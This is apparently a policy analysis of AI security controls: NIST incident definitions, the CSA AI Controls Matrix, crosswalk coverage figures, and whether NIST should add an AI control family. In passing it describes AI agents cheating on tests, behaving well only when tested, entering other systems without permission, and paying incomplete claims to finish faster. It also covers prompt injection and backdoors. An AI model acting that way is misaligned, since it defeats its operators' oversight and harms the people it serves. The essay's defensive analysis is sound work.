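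The institute also warns that an agent able to recognize a test might behave well during it and misbehave afterward, as an employee might after a probation period. But an agent is easier to check and control than an employee in some ways. The insurer can run the same version through a thousand invented claims, stop every copy at once and read its written reasoning. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with such reasoning, in which agents were often explicit about cheating. Reading the reasoning will help only as long as it reflects what the model does.

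### What counts as an incident

Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that an authorized agent that causes harm doesn't fit the incident definitions in NIST's incident response guide (SP 800-61) or in FISMA, the US law on federal information security. The digest by Wallsten and Oh Lam that reports this objection doesn't give the companies' reasoning, but the wording of the law suggests an explanation.

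Under FISMA, an event is an incident if it jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or if it violates a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. The assistant that pays incomplete claims has authority to make payments. Unless the insurer has written a rule against paying such claims, the assistant may not have violated a policy. Employees could see these payments continue for weeks and still have no incident to report.

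The objection has less force in the other cases. The claims handler broke the acceptable-use rules he signed, so his forgeries count as an incident even though the insurer's own data is safe. The agents at Hugging Face entered another company's systems without permission, which is clearly an incident.

In the NIST presentation *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) says that the guide is for cybersecurity incidents and that an AI system meets the working definition when it is the victim or target. The insurer's assistant is neither. In a talk abstract that NIST (2026) published, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argues that every phase of incident response needs rethinking for AI, but he too discusses models and agents under attack.

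Other NIST slides cover a broader range of possible AI incidents, including reward hacking, encouraging a user's delusions, and helping a criminal create a biological weapon. They also include the question of whether existing guidance is sufficient. NIST plans to start with two workstreams, one of them to update cybersecurity incident response for attacks on AI.

Definitions matter because they determine who has to act. OpenAI says that agents' behavior doesn't always fit its safety or security incident categories, and that leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the message board at the time. It doesn't say that a definition led its staff to let the test continue on June 27. OpenAI is now writing rules for when staff must escalate signs of misaligned behavior. For its most severe alerts, it expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within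 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The insurer could adopt a similar rule without waiting for NIST. Its response plan could define an incident to include any series of payments that defeats the purpose of the claims process, even if the assistant had permission to make each one. The plan would also have to name an employee authorized to switch the assistant off. In a test environment, an assessor could then run a script that pays ten incomplete claims from the assistant's account and time how long someone takes to stop it.

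### Whether a security catalog should deal with these harms

These harms can be seen either as safety problems, which a security catalog was never meant to solve, or as security problems that the catalog leaves out. NIST treated the two sources of harm differently in its request for information on agents. It did not seek comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, and referred to its draft guidance for developers, AI 800-1, which covers such misuse. But it counted the behavior of uncompromised models as a security risk when that behavior threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

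There is a good argument for keeping misuse out of security baselines. A dishonest claims handler could also forge estimates with a word processor, and nobody would call SP 800-53 deficient for failing to stop him. Few security assessors know enough to judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous. Unlike a word processor, though, a model can supply skills that its user lacks, and its operator can often see what he asks for. This is a strong reason for somebody to be responsible for misuse, but that responsibility need not belong in a security baseline. The case for including it is stronger when the user wants to attack computers, because his victims then suffer the kind of loss that security controls exist to prevent.

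Harmful actions by agents are much harder to exclude from the scope of security. The baselines already cover accidents as well as attacks, so their controls apply whatever anyone intended. Hugging Face needed to isolate uploaded files whether the intruder was a criminal or an agent trying to pass a test. Likewise, OpenAI needed to separate credentials and act on alerts regardless of intent. Organizations that classify such events only as safety problems might assign them to people with no authority over accounts and networks.

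The tendency to take such actions, however, comes largely from training. An insurer that downloads a model can't inspect what the developer rewarded, and an assessor can't tell from access lists whether the model tends to cheat. Addressing this tendency is mainly the developer's job, though the insurer can test the finished assistant.

The assistant that pays incomplete claims falls between these categories. It hasn't exceeded its access, and the claims department needs to fix the problem by changing how it scores new versions. The security team should still be involved, since it keeps the logs and can disable the assistant's account while the department improves the scoring.

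## What AI-specific catalogs add, and whether it calls for new control families

While NIST works on its overlays, other organizations have published their own AI catalogs. One is the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that already had a widely used catalog for cloud services. The first version of the matrix contains 243 control objectives (requirements much like NIST's controls) in 18 domains (which correspond to control families).

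Catteddu (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance's chief technology officer, writes in *Strategic Implementation of the CSA AI Controls Matrix* that traditional cybersecurity frameworks are insufficient for risks such as model manipulation and data poisoning. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) likewise calls for specialized approaches to data, infrastructure, models and applications. Comparing the matrix with older catalogs gives some idea of how many new requirements such approaches involve.

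### How much of the matrix is new

The Cloud Security Alliance built the AI matrix on its older *Cloud Controls Matrix*, which had 197 objectives in 17 domains. The first AI version had 46 more. The cloud matrix has since grown to 207 objectives (Cloud Security Alliance, *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*). Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 in the AI matrix and says it includes all of the cloud matrix. That leaves 40 objectives that are only in the AI matrix, or 16 percent of its total. The difference probably shrank because the cloud matrix adopted some objectives that first appeared in the AI version.

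Thirteen of the 40 additions are in Model Security, the only domain created for AI. The other 27, about two-thirds, are in domains that already existed for cloud services. For example, the rules on logging what users send to a model are in the logging domain, and the restrictions on agents' access are in the identity and access management domain.

According to *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025), the alliance labels each objective as applying to AI, cloud services or both, so the number it labels AI-specific may not be forty. Some of the additions also go beyond security, such as the objectives on bias, explainability and ethics committees, which SP 800-53 was never meant to cover.

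The matrix also divides responsibility for each objective among model providers, application providers, customers, cloud providers and companies whose platforms connect models to business systems. Under NIST's catalog, organizations have to work out this division themselves. The insurer would still need to read the guidelines for at least two of these roles, because it both fine-tunes a model and builds an application around it.

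### What the Model Security domain requires

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives the full wording of the 13 Model Security objectives, with steps for auditors. The table lists the objectives beside the closest entries in SP 800-53. Matching them takes judgment, so another reader might choose differently in some rows.

| Objective | What it requires | Closest SP 800-53 entry | In the moderate baseline |
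|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-01 | Secure the training pipeline | AC-6, CM-2 | Yes |
| MDS-02 | Scan model files throughout their life and whenever they change hands | RA-5, SI-3 (malicious code protection) | Yes |
| MDS-03 to MDS-05 | Document each model and check that the documents match the current version | SA-5 (system documentation) | Yes |
| MDS-06 | Assess the attacks that each model faces | SA-11(2) | No |
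| MDS-07 | Harden the model against those attacks | No close match | No |
| MDS-08 | Compare hashes of model files at least once a year and after any change of hands | SI-7 | Yes |
| MDS-09 | Sign models, and verify the signature at every transfer or loading | SI-7(15) | No |
| MDS-10 | Monitor the model's performance for sudden changes | No close match | No |
| MDS-11 | Prepare for the failure of the model or its servers | CP-2 (contingency plan) | Yes |
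| MDS-12 | Assess the risks of open models | RA-3 (risk assessment) | Yes |
| MDS-13 | Use secure file formats for models where applicable | CM-7 | Yes |

Nine of the 13 controls have a reasonable counterpart in the moderate baseline, but the matrix can still be more useful. For example, MDS-13 names the file formats that an engineer applying CM-7 would have to think of herself.

Other objectives have the same limits as the controls they resemble. MDS-08 and MDS-09 would reveal that someone had replaced the insurer's weights, but not that the weights contained the shop owner's backdoor.

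MDS-10 adds a useful control, under which the insurer could track the share of small claims that the assistant approves each week. If the share jumped from 80 to 88 percent, an employee would examine the recent approvals and might discover that a new version was paying incomplete claims to finish faster. System monitoring (SI-4) mainly covers attacks and unauthorized use, so a company could comply with it without ever watching this figure. But a few extra payments to the shop owner would hardly change the weekly share.

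MDS-07 is the most ambitious objective and the hardest to satisfy. The auditor has to confirm that the hardening techniques effectively mitigate the weaknesses the provider has identified. The objective doesn't set a success rate or specify how hard the testers should try, so MetaSecAlign, a defense that resisted fixed attacks but not adaptive ones, could pass or fail depending on the test.

The audit steps for open models also show how a catalog can make weak defenses look credible. They list defensive distillation as a possible safeguard. This method trains a second model on the first one's output probabilities so that the second model is less sensitive to small input changes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already defeated this defense in 2016. The steps also list obscuring the weights, which is of limited use when anyone can download and run the model.

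The guidelines contain editorial mistakes too. The steps for MDS-13 appear in the edition for model providers but describe the duties of platform companies. An auditor would have to work out which steps still apply.

### Requirements for inputs, agents and logs

The matrix's input validation objective (AIS-09) comes closer to covering prompt injection than SI-10 does. It requires organizations to validate or filter input "against adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour". An insurer that checked only file types and character sets would have trouble claiming that it met this objective. The audit steps also call for testers to attack the system regularly, including in several languages and through images.

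This improves on SI-10 in wording and verification, but it doesn't make the filter better at recognizing a hidden instruction in a repair estimate. The objective also applies "as necessary" and according to the organization's own policies, so the company decides how much to filter.

The objective on agents (AIS-11) is one sentence: "Establish security boundaries for agents." For model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance treats refusals and output filters inside the model as the first line of enforcement. That may suit a developer that doesn't control its customers' tools. For the insurer, fixed rules in the payment system offer much stronger protection, so an auditor who looked mainly at refusals would be checking the weaker protection.

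Two logging objectives, LOG-15 and LOG-16, are easier to put into practice. They require organizations to log every model input and output, including the content. SP 800-53 lets an organization choose which events to log, so the insurer could comply by recording only that a payment took place. Full logs would help an investigator trace a hidden instruction, but they would also contain medical reports, so the insurer would need to restrict access to the logs and delete them on schedule.

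### Gaps against ISO and other frameworks

The alliance publishes crosswalks from the AI matrix to several other frameworks, but none includes a count of gaps against ISO/IEC 27001. Reavis (2025), *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, compares the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organization. It mentions ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion 27002 only as possible sources of controls to close partial gaps.

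Bregkou reports how the 247 objectives in the current version compare with five frameworks:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

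The share of objectives without a gap ranges from 7 to 85 percent across the frameworks. Much of this variation comes from differences in their intended scope. AIUC-1 lacks 104 of the objectives, but 97 of those concern areas such as physical security and staffing, which it leaves by design to ISO/IEC 27001 and similar standards. Of the other 150 objectives, it lacks only seven, or about 5 percent. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework similarly leaves computer infrastructure to SP 800-53.

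The seven missing objectives are more informative than the total. They include secure model formats, tests of AI incident response, and a specific requirement on prompt injection (AIS-15). An insurer certified under both ISO/IEC 27001 and AIUC-1 could use such a list to look for anything it had missed and add it to its statement of applicability, without waiting for a new edition of Annex A.

AI security documents from standards bodies also differ in whether they set requirements or offer guidance. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles. ISO/IEC 27090, still a draft in 2025, offers guidance on threats to AI systems. A company could use that guidance to choose controls for its ISO/IEC 27001 program, but the guidance alone doesn't require the company to implement them.

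### One set of ratings and four coverage figures

The alliance's published mappings don't include SP 800-53, but Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* provides a crosswalk that rates how well NIST's controls address each of the 243 objectives in an earlier version of the matrix. It rates 37 objectives at 85 percent or higher, which it calls full coverage. Another 161 have substantial coverage (65 to 84 percent), 43 have partial coverage (40 to 64 percent) and two have weak coverage.

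The result depends on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | Objectives counted as covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only full coverage | 37 | 15 percent |
| Full or substantial coverage | 198 | 81 percent |
| At least partial coverage | 241 | 99 percent |
| Average of all the ratings | Not applicable | 74.4 percent |

SP 800-53 fully covers only 15 percent of an AI security catalog, but it covers 99 percent at least partly. Both figures come from the same ratings, so supporters and opponents of new controls could each cite an accurate number that favors their position.

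The average depends on ratings that nobody else can reproduce. Open Security Architecture calls them informed estimates and doesn't publish a rule for choosing between, say, 65 and 84 percent. The average would be 63 percent if every objective had the lowest rating in its band, and 83 percent if every objective had the highest.

The average also gives every objective the same weight, so strong coverage of ordinary computing could easily hide a large weakness in the parts about AI. The matrix has 21 objectives on encryption and key management but only one specifically on preventing and detecting data poisoning. A catalog that fully covered the first group and ignored data poisoning would therefore score only slightly lower. If, hypothetically, NIST's controls covered the 197 older cloud objectives at 80 percent and the 46 additions at 50 percent, the average would still be about 74 percent.

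The bigger problem is that many descriptions don't match their titles. The description under "API Security" is about resistance to adversarial inputs, the one under "Source Code Management" is about monitoring a model while it runs, and the one under the data poisoning title is about governing synthetic data. In the Model Security domain, 12 of the 13 entries have this mismatch. For example, the entry titled for model signing covers membership inference and other privacy attacks. Some descriptions would fit a neighboring title, which suggests that they were written for a different version of the list.

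These errors affect the objectives that matter most to the dispute. AIS-15, which Bregkou identifies as the requirement on prompt injection, is titled "Prompt Differentiation" in the crosswalk, but the text below that title is about fairness, explainability and human oversight. The insurer therefore can't use any rating it received to judge whether NIST's controls address hidden instructions.

Some mistakes concern the NIST controls. The coverage analysis swaps two of them, describing CP-3 as testing contingency plans and CP-4 as training people to use them. A companion list from Open Security Architecture describes both correctly.

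That list also has surprising omissions. The crosswalk cites 144 base controls but no enhancements. It never cites SI-10 (input validation) or SI-15 (output filtering), even for its objectives on input and output validation. It also omits AC-23, which includes limits on queries. These omissions may have made NIST's catalog look weaker than it is, so the crosswalk's errors don't all favor one side.

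The crosswalk also draws on the whole catalog. It matches one objective on software libraries to SR-4, which is in none of the three security baselines, and several testing objectives to CA-8 (penetration testing), which is only in the high baseline. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that an organization using the moderate baseline had the necessary controls.

### Why a match doesn't show that a control is enough

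A more careful crosswalk would fix most of these errors, but a match would still show only that a control contributes to an objective, not that an organization with the control has achieved it.

The entry on application security testing is one of those whose text fits its title. The crosswalk matches it to penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and developer testing. The insurer could produce evidence for all three controls by hiring testers to attack its upload page, scanning its software libraries for known flaws, and checking that the assistant drafts correct decisions. But it still would not know whether the assistant resists prompt injection unless someone had also tested it with an instruction hidden in a repair estimate.

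Matching more controls to a risk doesn't necessarily reduce it. Three controls may all address the upload server without protecting the model. A rating based on the number of matches would rise, even though an attacker could succeed just as easily as before. Showing that the controls are enough requires running the attack with all of them in place and measuring how often it succeeds.

The same caution applies to objectives in the AI matrix. A crosswalk between two catalogs compares only their requirements. If an AI catalog requires companies to separate instructions from data, and NIST adopts the same requirement, the crosswalk will show full coverage even though developers still lack a reliable way to make a language model keep the two separate.

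### Four remedies for a gap

NIST could respond to a gap by adding guidance to an existing control, adding an existing control to a baseline, writing a new control or enhancement, or creating a new family. These options differ mainly in what they would require an organization to do.

Added guidance is enough when a control already requires the right thing and engineers need help applying it. For example, the OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*, a collection of advice from an open security project, recommends that organizations securing development systems add training data, test data and model parameters to the list of assets their existing security program protects. The insurer can then encrypt its fine-tuning data and restrict access to it under rules it already has.

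Much of the AI matrix works this way too. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the requirement for an annual independent assessment could apply to any business. The accompanying guidance recommends assessors who know AI and, where applicable, tests with adversarial inputs. But as with the discussion text in NIST's overlay outline, a company can ignore this guidance and still satisfy the requirement.

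When a suitable control exists but organizations don't have to implement it, the better remedy is to add it to the baseline. This applies to two of the Model Security objectives, assessing the attacks each model faces (SA-11(2)) and verifying signatures (SI-7(15)). The insurer also has reason to add SR-4, which would help it remove poisoned claims, and IA-9, which would require the assistant to authenticate to the payment system.

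If NIST added controls for models to the moderate baseline, every organization with a moderate-impact system would have to implement them or record why they didn't apply, even if the system contained no model. An overlay can add the same controls only where they are relevant.

A new control or enhancement makes sense when engineers know a working technique and no existing entry clearly requires it. For example, the insurer can put its payment checks under access enforcement or information flow enforcement, but it could also comply with those controls without the checks. A new enhancement to AC-3 could require organizations to check high-impact requests from a model against rules that the model can't change. Each organization would define which requests are high-impact, and an assessor could test the rules with a script.

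Monitoring a model's performance is another candidate. An enhancement to SI-4 could require the organization to choose metrics, set limits and investigate any result outside them. Hardening a model against prompt injection is a less promising candidate because organizations currently have no dependable way to meet such a requirement.

NIST can add such entries without reorganizing the catalog. Release 5.2.0 added three entries to existing families: a control on designing systems for cyber resiliency (SA-24) and enhancements on log formats (SA-15(13)) and finding the root causes of flaws (SI-2(7)). Other publishers do the same for AI. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security programs, has put a draft requirement specific to AI systems under its existing heading for technical vulnerabilities.

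NIST's record on controls for particular technologies is mixed. Its catalog has a separate control for mobile devices (AC-19), which is in all three security baselines. But in the 2020 revision, NIST withdrew its control on internet telephony (SC-19) because it was specific to one technology, and told organizations to treat telephony like any other technology. An AI control would be easier to defend if it described a lasting problem, such as a program acting on text from untrusted sources, rather than one type of model.

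Adding a new control family is the largest change and the hardest to justify by counting gaps. Of the 13 objectives in the Model Security domain, nine mainly need guidance and two need a stronger baseline selection. Only the remaining two, on hardening and performance monitoring, seem to need new entries. The 27 additions outside that domain might require more new entries, but the alliance placed them under existing headings.

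### The case for an AI family

Supporters of a separate AI family can point to NIST's 2020 decision to move its supplier controls out of the acquisition family and into a new one, SR. Purchasing staff might reasonably have treated those controls as their own concern, although a compromised supplier can also affect engineering and operations. The move made the subject easier to find and gave NIST a place to add related controls.

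A new family can also change who is responsible. Apart from program management, every family in SP 800-53 begins with a control that requires a policy, written procedures and an official to manage them. If NIST created an AI family and put its first control in the moderate baseline, the insurer would have to name someone to manage its AI security policy and procedures. At present, its security team and its data scientists might each assume that the other is looking for backdoors. The official wouldn't find a backdoor herself, but she would notice that neither group was checking for one.

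Assessors might benefit too. Testing for prompt injection or leaked training data takes skills that many assessors lack. With a new family, an organization could see which part of an assessment needs a specialist, and training programs would have a defined subject to teach. The privacy family (PT), which NIST also added in 2020, is a partial precedent. Its controls cover the handling of personal information, often involve privacy officials, and belong to a privacy baseline separate from the three security baselines.

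The argument for a new control family is stronger if many more AI controls are coming. Two or three new enhancements can go almost anywhere in the catalog. But if researchers develop reliable tests for backdoors and ways to limit what agents pass on to one another, the catalog might eventually have dozens of related entries spread over ten families, and an engineer would have trouble finding them all.

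### The case against an AI family

The main objection is that a new heading doesn't create a working defense. When NIST moved its control on counterfeit components from the acquisition family to SR-11, engineers didn't gain a better way to recognize counterfeits. A control titled "Prompt Injection Prevention" would leave the insurer with the same filters, which fail against persistent attackers. It might even increase the insurer's risk if a manager saw the control marked as implemented and raised the assistant's payment limit.

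Supporters can answer that the same is true of any control, and that a separate AI family may attract money and staff. That is fair, but a requirement can also lead companies to spend it on the wrong things. If assessors ask for a filter, companies will buy filters. The insurer would do better to spend the money on its price list and payment rules, which belong under access control whether or not an AI family exists.

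A separate family could also divide work that belongs together. The assistant's account, the engineers' accounts and the payment system's permissions all affect what a hidden instruction can achieve. If NIST put the assistant's permissions in an AI family and left the others in Access Control, two teams might each check only half of the system. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sorts AI safeguards into several families, including access control, secure development, data provenance and model integrity, which suggests that they don't naturally form one group. It also shows that safeguards such as access control apply from design through operation.

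Someone would also have to decide which systems the family applies to. The claims assistant clearly contains AI, but the insurer may also use a spam filter, a fraud score and a spreadsheet formula fitted to past claims. A broad definition would create a lot of paperwork for low-risk tools, while a narrow one might exclude the fraud score, which attackers can also evade. The family's name might also have to change. NIST has already had to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the title of its overlay project, and renaming a family would mean changing every security plan and crosswalk that refers to it.

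On the present evidence, the case for a few new controls is stronger than the case for a new family. The payment checks and performance monitoring address omissions, engineers know how to build them, and both fit within existing families. NIST also doesn't have to settle the question now. It first put supply-chain controls in the acquisition family and created a separate family later. It could do the same for AI if the new controls became numerous enough and organizations found that they needed different staff and tests to make them work.
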